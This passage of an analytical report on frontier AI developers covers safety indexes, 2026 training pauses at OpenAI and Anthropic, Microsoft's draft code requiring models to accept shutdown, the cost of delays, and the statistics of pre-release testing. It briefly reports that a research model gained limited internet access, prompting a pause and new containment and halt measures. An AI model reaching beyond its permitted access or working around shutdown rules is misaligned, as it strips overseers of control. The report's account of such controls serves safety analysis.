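The index has its own biases. It relies mostly on what companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Some indicators reward a company for answering the institute's survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, neither of which has much to do with testing. The index also doesn't cover Apple, or Microsoft and Amazon, which have the biggest cloud businesses, so it provides no evidence on three of the five largest diversified companies.

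### Pauses and promises

The best-documented pauses of 2026 came from AI-only developers. In August, OpenAI said a model called Astra might have reached its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and it stopped internal uses of the model that did not meet new security rules. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* calls this the first time an AI company had publicly limited its own staff's use of a model. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

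In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Earlier that year it had weakened its formal promise to pause, so it was more cautious here than its rules required.

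The companies gave something up by making these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence than a published principle. But OpenAI paused because its containment had failed, and a company that never had such a failure would have had less reason to stop. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during its delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

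Google has been more cautious about who gets a model first than about whether to train it. It released Gemini 4 in stages, for example. Demis Hassabis has said he would support a pause in frontier development, as have OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Future of Life Institute notes that all of these offers depend on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time.

In September, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability and above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Such a rule could have mattered in the tests that reached real companies. However, Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide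 its models from 2027. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, not the ones it licenses for Copilot.

### Who can afford to wait?

A diversified company can survive a delay more easily than an AI-only developer. Meta's advertising revenue kept growing while its models lagged, but an AI-only developer that fell so far behind might be unable to raise money for its next model. A diversified company can also use its chips elsewhere during a pause. If a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI sat idle for 11 days, OpenAI would waste about $60 million, at $1.30 an hour for each H100 equivalent. Google could rent its idle chips to cloud customers who are waiting for them. OpenAI could use some of its own to run ChatGPT, so the difference between the two companies may be smaller than this estimate.

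A company that can delay a release may not want to. In an essay in August 2026, Zuckerberg suggested that any precaution that slows American releases by even a month is a danger, because China might get ahead. Platformer criticises the essay for ignoring harms that a company cannot correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. The column's writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the criticism does not depend on who makes it, because fixing a model after release does not help if its first failure is a catastrophe. Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, had signed a public call for the US government to develop ways to slow AI down.

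A large company has more reputation and money at stake, though penalties can be small next to its income. Reviewers for the index cite a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which equals about 13 hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Four American states are seeking $1.4 trillion over related failures, according to Platformer, which would be a much stronger deterrent. Both cases concern Meta's social networks more than its AI models, but they suggest how hard it is for executives to predict what a failure would cost.

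Thorough testing matters more when a model has more users. If testers try *n* typical questions and see no dangerous answers, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. After 100,000 clean answers, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 33,000. At that rate, a model with 10 million users who each ask five questions a day would give 1,500 dangerous answers daily, and the same model with a billion users would give 150,000. Real testers concentrate on risky questions, so they find faults faster than this, but the hundredfold difference between the two cases remains.

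A company with that many users should therefore test for longer or start with fewer people. Amazon did this with Alexa+ and Google did it with AI Overviews, but Meta did not with Llama 4. Amazon and Google were also avoiding errors that customers would see at once, such as a missed alarm or a wrong answer at the top of a search page. Customers have no similar way of noticing that a model would help a stranger make a weapon, so a company's willingness to delay a release over visible errors is a poor guide to whether it would delay one over this kind of danger.
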